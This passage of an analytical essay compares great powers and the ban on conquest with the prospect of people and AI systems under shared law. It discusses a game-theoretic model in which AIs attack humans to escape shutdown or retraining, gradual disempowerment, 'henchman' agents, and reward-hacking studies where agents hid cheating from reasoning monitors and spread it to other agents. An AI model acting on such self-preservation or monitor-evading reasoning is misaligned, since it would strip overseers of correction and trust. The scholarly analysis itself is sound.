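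Simmons and Hopkins had a stronger objection to the method. Removing von Stein's correction for hidden influences raised the estimate for the first year only from about 10 points to 14. Other choices, especially how to account for the time since a country's last restrictions, explained most of the gap between the two studies. Simmons and Hopkins then matched countries that signed with similar ones that did not, and estimated an effect of 24 points in the year after signing, but the plausible range ran from 4 to 43 points, and matching can't account for unmeasured differences.

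Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues tried again in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (2018), using a model that allows for hidden influences but makes less rigid assumptions about them.

| Study | How it handles countries' reasons for signing | Estimated reduction in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | Ignores them | 50 points |
| Simmons | Controls for measured differences | Up to 27 points |
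| von Stein | Also estimates hidden influences | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matches similar countries | 24 points in the year after signing |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | Estimates hidden influences more flexibly | About 6 points, with an effect lasting a decade |

The studies measure slightly different things, so their figures are not strictly comparable. The fairest reading of the dispute is probably that of Braumoeller and colleagues, who concluded that both sides were partly right. Countries that stayed out would have had to change more than those that signed, which is evidence of screening, but signing also had a modest and lasting effect on the countries that did sign.

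An average effect across more than a hundred countries is little evidence about great powers in particular, because it could be real even if the strongest member was unaffected. The United States accepted the IMF's Article VIII in 1946, when nearly every other country was short of dollars and Washington had no reason to restrict payments in them.

### The ban on conquest

The ban on conquest matters more to small states than any other rule. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence". Almost every state belongs to the United Nations, so researchers cannot compare states that accepted the ban with states that did not. Instead, they mostly compare the periods before and after 1945.

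In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000. Sixty-six of them died, meaning they formally lost control of their foreign policy to another state, and 50 of those deaths were violent. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially vulnerable. *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine* gives the examples of Korea in 1905 and Estonia in 1940. Before 1945 a state disappeared about once every three years. After 1945 violent deaths almost stopped, although the number of states roughly tripled. The main exceptions were South Vietnam in 1975 and, for seven months, Kuwait.

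Fazal credits a norm, or shared belief about how states should behave, that the United States did much to promote. Woodrow Wilson defended small states' territory after the First World War. Fazal notes in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) that this was easier for Wilson because the United States had already finished its own conquests. Downs and his co-authors might have called the rule shallow for Washington, but it demanded far more of countries that still wanted their neighbours' land.

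Mark Zacher, who named this belief the territorial integrity norm in 2001, found that about four in five wars over territory in earlier centuries ended with land changing hands, compared with only about 30 per cent of 40 such conflicts between 1946 and 2000. He thought Western governments had come to see border changes by force as a cause of world wars. Many new states had their own reason to support the norm, because colonial powers had drawn their borders with little regard for the people who lived there, and one successful claim to territory could encourage others. In 1964 African leaders promised to respect the borders they had inherited.

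But a conquest may fail because someone fought back. Al Majalla's *Are land grabs becoming the norm in today's world?* lists Somalia's 1977 invasion of Ethiopia and Argentina's 1982 attempt to take the Falkland Islands among the failures. Neither defender could have relied on the UN Charter alone. Soviet weapons and Cuban troops saved Ethiopia, and a British fleet retook the Falklands.

The ban was also supposed to protect states' political independence, but it leaves a large gap there. American forces overthrew the governments of Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. Fazal counts some of the resulting occupations as violent state deaths, even though the United States did not want either country's land and their borders stayed much the same. A small state whose borders survive an invasion has still kept something valuable, since it may recover its independence later.

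### Altman's evidence on small seizures

Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, collected more complete data on attempts to take territory and found that Zacher's account fits only part of the record. Attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but attempts to seize small pieces of territory remained far more common than earlier studies had recognized.

The way states take land has also changed. Before 1945, a state that wanted land often started a war and then occupied a large area. Now it more often seizes a small place quickly and hopes the victim will not fight for it, a tactic known as a *fait accompli*. The targets tend to have few inhabitants and no garrison. China, for example, occupied Mischief Reef, an uninhabited reef about 130 nautical miles from the Philippine island of Palawan. In early 1995 the Philippines discovered that China had put up structures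 there, protested, and did not try to retake the reef.

If states had come to believe that taking land is wrong, small seizures should have declined along with large ones. Instead, states chose smaller and less defended places, as they would if they mainly wanted to avoid war. Altman therefore concludes that the real restraint is on aggression likely to lead to war, and that conquest changed because war declined, rather than the reverse.

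This is strong evidence against the broadest version of the norm, but weaker evidence against a narrower one. Governments may care much more about the disappearance of a member of the United Nations than about the seizure of a reef, and the expectation that others will help the victim is one reason a large invasion is now likely to bring a long war. In that case, the rule would be part of the reason governments fear war. Altman's data show which kinds of conquest declined, but they can't fully separate the effect of the rule from the effect of that fear.

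### Rival explanations

Nuclear weapons probably help to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. They explain much less about South America or Africa, where most borders held even though hardly any country had nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector. Britain's nuclear weapons did not deter Argentina from invading the Falkland Islands in 1982. Nuclear weapons can also help a conqueror by discouraging outsiders from defending its victim.

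Other scholars emphasize trade and the changing value of land. A country can usually buy oil or wheat more cheaply than it can capture them, and skilled workers and companies may flee an invader. Japan lost its empire in 1945 and was far richer 30 years later. These economic changes may well have made large conquests less attractive, but they do not explain the seizures that continued. Altman and Lee (2022) find in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that neither the material value of a disputed place nor the ethnic ties of its people explains most of these seizures. States more often took land "to be seen seizing it", and the idea frequently came from military officers with careers to advance.

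American power is the most serious rival explanation, because the United States became dominant at the same time as the ban on conquest took hold. It could punish conquerors and often wanted to, but it made exceptions for its friends. The day before Indonesia invaded East Timor in December 1975, Gerald Ford told President Suharto that the United States would not press him on the issue, and American weapons deliveries continued after the invasion. The United States seems to have been pursuing its interests more than obeying a rule.

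If American power, more than the ban on conquest, has kept states from seizing territory, conquest should become more common as that power declines or Washington loses interest. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Monica Hakimi on Territorial Conflict and International Law*, Hakimi says that conflicts over territory are increasing and warns that their spread could be catastrophic while American influence is under pressure. The United States, which once championed the ban, has itself threatened Greenland. But a weakening norm would produce the same pattern, so this evidence does not show whether American power or the norm was the main restraint.

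### Kuwait and Ukraine

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and soon declared it an Iraqi province. The Security Council unanimously declared the annexation void and imposed a trade embargo. It authorized force in November, and a US-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out by the end of February 1991. A UN fund later took a share of Iraq's oil revenue and paid $52.4 billion to the victims of the invasion, with the last payment in 2022.

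The rule against conquest helped Kuwait after Iraq invaded in 1990. It gave the Soviet Union, which had armed Iraq for years, a reason to vote with the United States, and it made it easier for Arab governments to defend their support for an American-led war. But American leaders had ample reason to act even without a treaty, because Kuwait and Iraq together had about a fifth of the world's known oil and Iraqi troops stood on the border of Saudi Arabia.

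Iraq's invasion of Iran in September 1980 is a useful comparison, because the attacker and the Charter rule were the same as in 1990 but the great powers' interests were different. The Security Council asked both sides to stop fighting and did not call on Iraq to withdraw. Iran was holding American diplomats hostage and had few allies, and Iraq did not try to annex the whole country. The comparison is close to the test that Keohane and Martin proposed, and the result favours Mearsheimer.

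Russia posed a harder problem than Iraq because it has a Security Council veto and the world's largest nuclear arsenal. In 1994 it had promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons left on its soil. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea with very little fighting, which broadly fits Altman's research, and then backed separatists in eastern Ukraine. The General Assembly declared the Crimean referendum invalid by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. Western sanctions were limited, and in 2015 German and other European companies agreed with Russia's Gazprom to build a new gas pipeline.

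In February 2022 Russia invaded and tried to take control of all of Ukraine. That October the Assembly voted 143 to five to reject Russia's annexation of four more regions. The United States and its allies imposed much heavier sanctions and sent weapons, but they would not fight Russia themselves. China and India, which abstained, kept buying Russian oil. Ukraine's army saved the state with a great deal of Western help, but at the end of 2025 Russia still held about a fifth of the country.

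The ban on conquest did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine, but it did affect what other governments would accept. Only a few, such as North Korea, have recognized Russia's annexations. Without recognition, a conquest remains open to challenge and the conqueror stays under sanctions. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls the invasion an outlier because Russia tried to take an entire country, but warns that others may be tempted to copy it if Moscow keeps what it has taken, especially with international recognition. In November 2025 an American draft peace plan proposed recognizing Crimea and two of the other annexed regions as Russian in practice. The United States had refused for half a century to accept the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states, which made it easier for them to reclaim their independence in 1991.

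### What scholars now think

Few scholars now argue that institutions never matter or that high compliance proves they do. Researchers agree that it became rare for conquest to eliminate whole states, but they disagree about why. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) still treats the norm's effect on survival as a "strong claim" that needs testing.

*Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich 2025) studies how nineteenth-century empires held back from conquest, which challenges the common view that the norm of territorial integrity came from the order built after 1945. In 1900, for example, the United States urged the other powers to preserve China's territory, while they kept the ports and trading privileges they had forced China to grant. Great powers can respect a weak country's borders to avoid fighting one another over it, and the weak country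 may gain little else from their restraint.

Altman's later work suggests a more practical kind of protection. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), the book *Taking Territory* draws on 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024 and finds that miscalculated small seizures set off many of the wars since 1945. A state that seizes an empty island is betting that nobody will fight for it. Even a small garrison makes that bet riskier, because the attacker must be willing to shoot first. The European soldiers in Greenland in January 2026 raised the risk in the same way.

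## Legal rights for AI systems as a bargain that protects people

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will be in the position of a small state. They could not defeat the AIs by force, so the AIs would need some other reason to leave them alone. A few economists, lawyers and philosophers think a shared legal order could provide one, because the AIs would benefit from it too. Their argument does not require the AIs to be kind or to share human values.

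### Hanson's argument for law

The economist Robin Hanson made this case in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law To Values*, after a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson thought they had overlooked law, which he considered more important. He wrote that people who had to move abroad would look for a country where their skills were in demand, good things were cheap, and theft and violence were kept in check, rather than choose one by its inhabitants' answers to a survey of values.

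Hanson reasoned that while robots are roughly as capable as people, people should want them to be productive and law-abiding, because both sides will gain from trade. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will have few skills to sell and will live on their savings, like retirees abroad, so they will mainly need robots to respect their property. Hanson expected robots to do so if they settled disputes among themselves by the same law that protected people. Even a small share of such a rich economy could keep people in comfort.

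A robot that owns things has its own reason to want theft punished. In a follow-up post, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson asked why the rest of society does not rob its retirees today, though it easily could. He answered that agreeing on a victim is hard, and that the first robbery would make the next one easier to organize, so many of the robbers would fear being next. Victims who live and work among everyone else would also hear of the plan early and could suggest someone else to rob.

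The comparison with retirees is too optimistic. Retirees can vote, and most workers expect to grow old, so workers who robbed retirees would be robbing their future selves. Both facts help the law protect the old. AIs don't expect to become human, so the law would have to protect people without much of that help.

Another early blog post, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are*, pointed out that AIs that wanted people to be happy would be far better than AIs that merely traded with them. A reader of Hanson's post objected that engineers who could make robots value the law could also give them other values. The best answer is that AIs don't have to value the law for its own sake if they need it for their own purposes. Hanson's proposal is therefore most useful if nobody learns to give AIs reliably good values.

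### The default conflict

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) turn a similar idea into a formal model. They consider AIs that have goals people do not want, can reason strategically, and are moderately powerful. Such AIs would have some chance of escaping human control, but fighting people would still be risky for them.

Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. A company will want to shut down or retrain an AI that pursues its own goals, because a more obedient one would earn more. The police and courts would support the company. The AI therefore has a reason to attack first. In the model, each side can either attack, by trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

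| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, people 1,000 | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | AIs 3,000, people 3,000 |

If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if neither had attacked. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

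Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect people to shut them down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would bring peace. If people still exploited the AIs but treated them better, so that AIs that obey got 1,500 and people got 3,500, the AIs would rather obey than fight. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have only 3,999 to share. The AIs would want more than 1,000 of it and people more than 3,000, so no division would satisfy both. People would also be tempted to cancel a right that cost them money, especially if they expected the AIs to grow stronger.

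### How contracts change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary contracts between people and AIs rather than a contract not to fight, because the winner of a war would leave no court in which to sue. An AI might, for example, develop a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. It would need property rights to keep what it earned. It would also need the right to sue anyone who deliberately damaged it, since otherwise people could force it to accept any terms by threatening to destroy it. Companies already have such rights, although they are not human.

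Each exchange in the model is worth only 3 to each side, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, whereas an attack ends trade for good. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a successful surprise attack.

This calculation gives distant earnings the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally mean only that more exchanges were needed, but that is true only up to a point. If each exchange is worth *d* times the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1−*d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.999, endless trade is worth 3,000, so no number of exchanges is enough. An AI that traded once a day could discount the next year by almost 20 per cent and still prefer trade, but one that traded once a month would have to discount it by less than 1 per cent. Salib and Goldstein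 expect billions of contracts, so their argument may still hold, but it requires trade to be large compared with what an attacker could seize.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict in recent times, and in an experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But trade does not guarantee peace. Britain was Germany's largest export market in 1913, and the two countries were at war the next year.

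Even very patient players might fight, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights early, while AIs are weak enough to exploit. Giving up the profit from exploiting them would be good evidence that people meant to trade. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) similarly suggests that a stable legal status could give advanced AIs a reason to cooperate.

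People and AIs don't yet have much reason to trust each other. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that even developers cannot read an AI's goals, that AIs have no reason to believe people are looking after their welfare, and that AIs have no recourse against people who break a deal. A right to sue would help with the last problem if human judges ruled fairly in cases against human defendants.

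### When seizing people's property would pay

Salib and Goldstein treat the AIs as a single player, which leaves out Hanson's point that AIs might need protection from one another. An invented example shows how much safer that need could make people.

Suppose AIs own 90 units of wealth and people own 10, and the AIs are strong enough to take the 10. Doing so has a probability *p* of destroying the protection of property among the AIs themselves, in which case they would lose their own 90 in the fighting that follows. The seizure brings in 10 and has an expected cost of 90*p*, so it pays only if *p* is below 10/90, or about 11 per cent. If *p* is 20 per cent, the AIs lose 8 on average and should leave people alone, but if it is 1 per cent, they gain 9.1 on average.

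| People own | AIs own | AI wealth lost if protection collapses | Seizure pays if the chance of collapse is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | All of it | 11% |
| 1 | 99 | All of it | 1% |
| 10 | 90 | One third | 33% |

In this example, people are safer when they own less, because there is less to steal. They are in more danger if the AIs could manage fairly well without law, for instance by each guarding its own computers.

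*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a blog post, argues that law could protect people less well if everyone can see a clear line between people and AIs. Law lasts because a large majority stands ready to punish anyone who robs anyone else. A would-be robber has to recruit a new majority in secret, and anyone he approaches may report him. But if AIs and people are plainly different, each AI can guess that the others will side with it against people, so nobody has to risk proposing the robbery. An AI with few computers might worry if the strong robbed the weak, but it would worry much less if AIs robbed humans, because the robbery would probably stop at that line.

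Both outcomes have happened before. Salib and Goldstein quote an account of Portugal, where the Inquisition confiscated the property of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners could not recover loans from a merchant in the Inquisition's prison, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant. The damage spread as Hanson would expect, probably in part because nobody knew whom the Inquisition would accuse next.

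In Georgia the line was much clearer. The United States Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that the state's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia gave the land to white settlers by lottery anyway, and in 1838 the US army drove out most of the Cherokee who remained, while white Georgians' own property stayed secure. Rules that keep the peace among strong powers can even help them take from weaker peoples. European governments met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 to agree on rules for claiming the African coast, and no African ruler took part.

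### Whether AIs could act together

Hanson's argument fails completely if the AIs behave as one. Salib and Goldstein think this is plausible for the first highly capable AI, since millions of copies with identical goals could coordinate as a single decision-maker. These copies would have no property disputes and so no need for a law to settle them, which means *p* would be zero in the example.

*Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes legal personhood for AIs, predicts that they will want protection from each other as well as from people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives this view some support. It says AIs could help settle conflicts, for example by monitoring agreements, but might also create harder cooperation problems among themselves, much as adults can stop children fighting and still fight one another. Nobody yet knows which effect will be stronger. Much probably depends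 on how many powerful AIs there are, because three could plan a seizure of power far more easily than three million.

If law is to protect people in this way, the line between people and AIs should be as blurred as possible. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* recommends a wide variety of robots, mixtures of robots and humans, and plenty of trade and friendship between the two. It warns against separate laws for robots and humans. In a 1994 essay on uploads, which are computer copies of human minds, Hanson similarly thought it unwise to keep uploads apart from society, tax them especially heavily or treat them as property.

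Salib and Goldstein's own proposal would keep some of the legal distinction between people and AIs. They would deny AIs any general right to privacy, to improve themselves or to copy themselves. They have good reasons, since AIs that copied themselves freely could soon outnumber people. These limits may make people safer now, but every such difference in legal status reminds AIs that they are on a different side from people, which could make people easier to single out later.

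### Whether AIs would go on needing people

People in Hanson's later stage live off their property and do not have to work. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, accept that AIs might trade with people for land or computers for a while, but they argue that once people had traded those away, peace would depend on people's labour still being worth something.

They think it could be, even if AIs were better at every task. Suppose a lawyer earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Doing them would cost her $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300 instead, although the accountant is slower. Similarly, an AI that wanted above all to discover prime numbers might hire people to look after its servers so that its chips could keep searching.

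The bargain works only if people do not use up the resource the AI is shortest of. An AI short of advanced chips could gain by hiring people, because people do not need those chips to live. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein admit that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Having something to sell also does not guarantee a living wage. If repairing a server itself would tie up chips worth $50 to an AI, it may pay a person up to $50 for the job. If chips become so plentiful that the same repair would cost the AI only $1, it will pay at most $1, which may be too little for the worker to live on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents a simplified projection in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

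Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to governments. They argue that states serve their citizens largely because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position, and if AI systems also ran its police and army, it would not have to worry about its forces refusing to fire on a crowd.

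Norway is a partial exception. It was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them. But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs their work, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state does not need its people at all.

### Whether rights would speed up the loss of power

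An AI with property rights could buy computers, political influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein recognize that this could make an AI too powerful for people to defeat when they might otherwise have defeated it. They still expect the rights to reduce the danger overall, because in their model a moderately powerful AI without rights is practically certain to attack, and at worst, they say, rights postpone the war. They would also attach legal duties to the rights, such as a ban on AIs improving themselves without human oversight.

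Their conclusion depends heavily on that near-certain attack. Suppose people would lose half of all wars fought now and every war fought later. If an AI without rights is certain to attack, people have a 50 per cent chance of losing, so granting rights helps if the chance of a later war is below 50 per cent. But if only one such AI in five would attack, the chance of losing is 10 per cent, and granting rights helps only if the chance of a later war is below 10 per cent.

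People could also lose their power without any war, in a process Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. Companies and governments hand work and decisions to AIs because those that refuse fall behind, and people slowly lose the means to influence companies or governments. Suppose people start with 10 units of wealth, growing at 5 per cent a year, and AIs start with 90, growing at 30 per cent. After 20 years people have about 26.5 units, but their share of the total has fallen from 10 per cent to less than 0.2 per cent.

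Kulveit and colleagues describe this as relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer afford necessities. If the price of land rose as fast as total wealth, the people in the example could buy only about a sixty-fifth as much land as before. Those who already owned land or shares in AI companies would do far better. But human shareholders would receive less if AIs kept more of their earnings. The rights Salib and Goldstein propose could therefore speed up this kind of loss even if they prevented a war.

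Law might not protect people from any of this, since it could all happen legally. Kulveit and colleagues add that AIs may come to write and interpret laws so complicated that people cannot use them without an AI's help. A person could then have a valid property right but no practical way to defend it. This is a stronger objection than the risk of sudden theft, because it applies even to AIs that never break a rule.

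*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) replies that accounts like this one assume that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their influence. That is a fair criticism of the timing, because people who are losing their jobs can still vote, strike and protest, and a society in turmoil may not keep building data centres at the same pace. But an interruption would help people only if they used it to change course.

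Another reply is that people could keep the ability to switch AIs off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that rights would not prevent this, because the law already balances one person's rights against another's, and a fair procedure could allow a shutdown. It admits that shutting down an AI without rights would take less paperwork. *Against Coercion* would make balancing rights this way harder by giving each AI an inalienable right to the computers it needs to exist. But an off-switch is most useful in an emergency, and gradual disempowerment may never produce one. By the time people are alarmed, their hospitals and food supply may depend on the systems they want to turn off.

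### How far the comparison with great powers goes

Because people are stronger than AIs for now, giving AIs rights would resemble Ikenberry's bargain, in which a leading power limits itself so that others will accept an order that outlasts its lead. The parallel is limited, but it holds on timing, since people have most to offer now, while AIs still depend on them for electricity, chips and legal recognition.

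AIs might not keep the bargain after overtaking people. A great power that expects to decline has a reason to preserve rules that will protect it later, but AIs may expect to keep getting stronger. West Germany is a closer precedent because it made its bargain before it recovered. But in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier's model, a large expected shift in power makes binding less likely, and the shift from people to AIs could be larger than any between states. The comparison is also limited because West Germany had American troops on its soil throughout.

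Salib and Goldstein's own model of war shows the difficulty. They suppose that a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. If the total is 100, war is worth 40 to each side, so both would prefer to split the full 100 equally. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 90 per cent, war would be worth 72 to them and 8 to people. The AIs would then have reason to overturn any settlement that gave them less than 72, so people could keep at most 28, however the original law had divided the resources.

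Great powers also need other countries. Iceland and Portugal had influence over the United States because it wanted bases on their territory. People may have nothing comparable to offer once AIs can run power stations and build chips for themselves. Salib and Goldstein suggest preparing a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, which would probably hurt the AIs more than people. That might deter AIs for a time, but the law would then rest on a threat of force.

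People build and train AI systems, so they have some influence over what those systems will try to do. No small state has had this advantage with a great power. Luxembourg, for example, could not decide what Germany would want. If training could make AIs reliably obey the law even when breaking it would benefit them, people would depend much less on remaining useful to AIs.

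## Legal duties for AI systems and who would enforce them

The legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that legislatures should require this disposition by placing duties directly on AI agents and making developers design agents that obey them. They define AI agents as systems that can do anything a person can do at a computer, with an expert's skill. The agents would not need rights to have duties, so people could adopt the proposal without the bargain that Salib and Goldstein recommend.

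### An agent that refuses illegal orders

Companies generally want agents that do what their users ask. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this loyalty within limits. Their law-following agent would refuse an illegal order even if obeying would help its user. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so serves its user. A henchman may look law-abiding most of the time, for the same reason that a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit when a police stop would be worse for him than a late delivery.

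AI henchmen and law-following agents behave differently when punishment is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a president in 2032 who orders military AI agents to assassinate an election rival. In 2024 the US Supreme Court gave presidents immunity from prosecution for some official acts, which on the dissenting justices' reading might cover such an order. A henchman would see little legal risk to the president and go ahead, whereas a law-following agent would refuse because the killing would still be murder.

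O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for their proposal is strongest in government. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, and a ruler who replaced them with AI agents that follow such orders would remove that check. Outside government, victims can sue the agent's owner, but immunity often protects the state and its officials from lawsuits. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore want governments to verify that agents will obey the law before giving them any official power.

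### Which laws, and how strictly

Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating a few rules, such as traffic rules for a driverless car, into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because AI systems can read laws in ordinary language. An agent could look up the relevant statutes and cases, reason about them, track changes in the law and consult a lawyer when the answer was unclear.

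Many crimes depend on what the offender intended, and scholars disagree about whether an AI can intend anything. For now, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a person who did what the AI did would probably be breaking the law. They leave open which test courts should eventually use.

They care most that agents obey the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and the basic rules on compensating people for harm, and don't insist on perfect obedience to every law. They would also consider letting an agent take some legal risk, because one that refused whenever it had any doubt would be nearly useless. But a loose standard would permit many offences. If an agent took 1,000 actions, each with a 90 per cent chance of being legal, about 100 would be illegal. A sensible standard would probably depend on the possible harm, and be much stricter for shutting down a hospital's computers than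 for using a photograph without permission.

Some customers would prefer an AI agent that will break the law for them, because every illegal act that an agent refuses may leave its user worse off. Developers therefore have a commercial reason not to make their agents too scrupulous. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that an old prediction, that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone could make them safe, has not come true.

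### Bad laws, loopholes and lawmakers

In a discussion of O'Keefe's early blog post *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, a critic argued that an AI that followed people's preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway, which might make giving an AI good values seem better than making it follow the law. The reply was that most people would still rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among agents that ignored it.

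O'Keefe and colleagues have since added the political argument that elected representatives make the law in a democracy, while the company that trains a commercial AI system largely decides its values. People who disagree deeply about abortion or taxes can still accept the same criminal code. This is a good reason to prefer law where values conflict, but if developers cannot reliably train an AI to have good values, they may not be able to train it to respect the law either.

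Some laws are also unjust. The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required citizens to help capture people who had escaped from slavery, and an agent that obeyed every law would have helped. Limiting the duty to a core of important laws avoids some of these cases. An agent that must refuse illegal acts can also still act on other values and refuse legal acts that are cruel, but not when the law requires them.

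Laws written for people may fit AI systems badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an action may be harmless when a person does it but harmful when AI systems do it at great speed or scale. One person may look up a neighbour's public records with little harm, but a million agents could compile files on everyone in the country. The paper also warns that many agents together could learn to get around rules against manipulating financial markets. It suggests that lawmakers may have to amend the law, which usually takes years.

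A capable agent could also find loopholes for its user, as good tax lawyers do. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to have a strong motivation to obey the law, which should make them less eager to look for loopholes. However, people disagree about the purpose of many laws, and a great power that wants to break a rule can often find a reading that permits it, as the United States did with its steel tariffs. An agent would therefore have to let a court correct its interpretation of the law.

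The most serious objection is that some people can change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The act received the two-thirds majority that the constitution required, although the government had kept the Communist deputies out by arresting them or driving them into hiding. An AI agent that only checked whether parliament had followed the voting rules might have obeyed every law that followed. Including constitutional law in the duty helps, because constitutions are usually harder to change than ordinary laws and often protect basic rights. But law-following AI would be better at stopping a ruler who breaks the law than one who has taken control of lawmaking.

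### Consent, exit and punishment

These duties would resemble criminal law more than a treaty between states.

| | Great power under international law | AI agent with a duty to follow the law |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | It must agree to most rules, and to a court's power to hear cases against it | Lawmakers impose the duty, and developers train the agent to accept it |
| Exit | It can usually leave a treaty after giving notice | It cannot legally leave, but it might escape human control, or someone might retrain it |
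| Punishment | Other states must act, and they may be weaker or unwilling | Courts and regulators punish the people who built or used it |

Legal duties for AI agents would have a clear advantage over a treaty because they would not depend on consent. The Marshall Islands could not sue six of the nuclear powers because those countries had not agreed to be sued, but no AI agent could refuse a court's jurisdiction. O'Keefe and colleagues draw on the long-established law of agency, which governs people who act for others. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains, that law assumes that agents have their own duty to obey the law, and it aims to stop the people they act for from profiting from harm to others.

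Exit is harder to prevent. An AI agent cannot withdraw by giving a year's notice, as the United States did from the World Health Organization, but its user may be able to take it outside the rules. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published, and a skilled user can often train away its refusals at little cost. A company could also run its agents in a country with weaker rules. An agent that copied itself to computers outside its developer's control would also have exited.

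O'Keefe and colleagues would direct punishment mainly at people. Fines and lawsuits could discourage companies and users from building or using henchmen. In the most dangerous settings, especially government, anyone wanting to use an agent would first have to show that it followed the law. O'Keefe and colleagues also consider denying henchmen access to large computing facilities.

All these measures assume that people still control the courts, police and data centres. At present people are stronger than AI systems, so they can enforce the law against them, whereas international law usually can't be enforced against a great power. If AI systems became strong enough to resist, people would be in Nicaragua's position after 1986, with a judgment in their favour and nobody to enforce it.

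### What training changes

Developers can shape what an AI system is disposed to do before it has any power, which a small state cannot do with a great power. If training works, an agent will refuse to break the law even when it could gain a great deal by doing so and nobody could punish it. The law would then bind the agent when the stakes are highest, which is when Schweller and Glaser expect institutions to fail.

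But training may teach an AI only to look obedient. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes earlier research by Baker and colleagues on agents that cheated at programming tasks. A monitor could detect the cheating by reading the agents' written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained the agents hard on it, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing their intention in their reasoning. In other studies, models that had learned to cheat on some tasks also cheated on unrelated ones.

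Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, says current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). In a letter of 29 November, its leaders told the prime minister that nobody knows how to ensure a model always acts as its developers intend (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026).

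Testing whether an AI agent obeys the law raises the same problem that Downs and his co-authors found with treaties. A henchman will pass any test in which breaking the law brings no benefit, just as a great power will obey a treaty that requires little of it. A useful test has to make breaking the law attractive and detection seem unlikely.

It also takes many tests to show that failures are rare. If an agent obeys the law in all 84 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those in the trials.

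### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Most tests examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly use agents in teams. Vaid's own research tested whether agents in teams learn to break rules from one another. It consisted of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and Vaid registered the experiments' design in advance. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and rejected correct code. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code to get past the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

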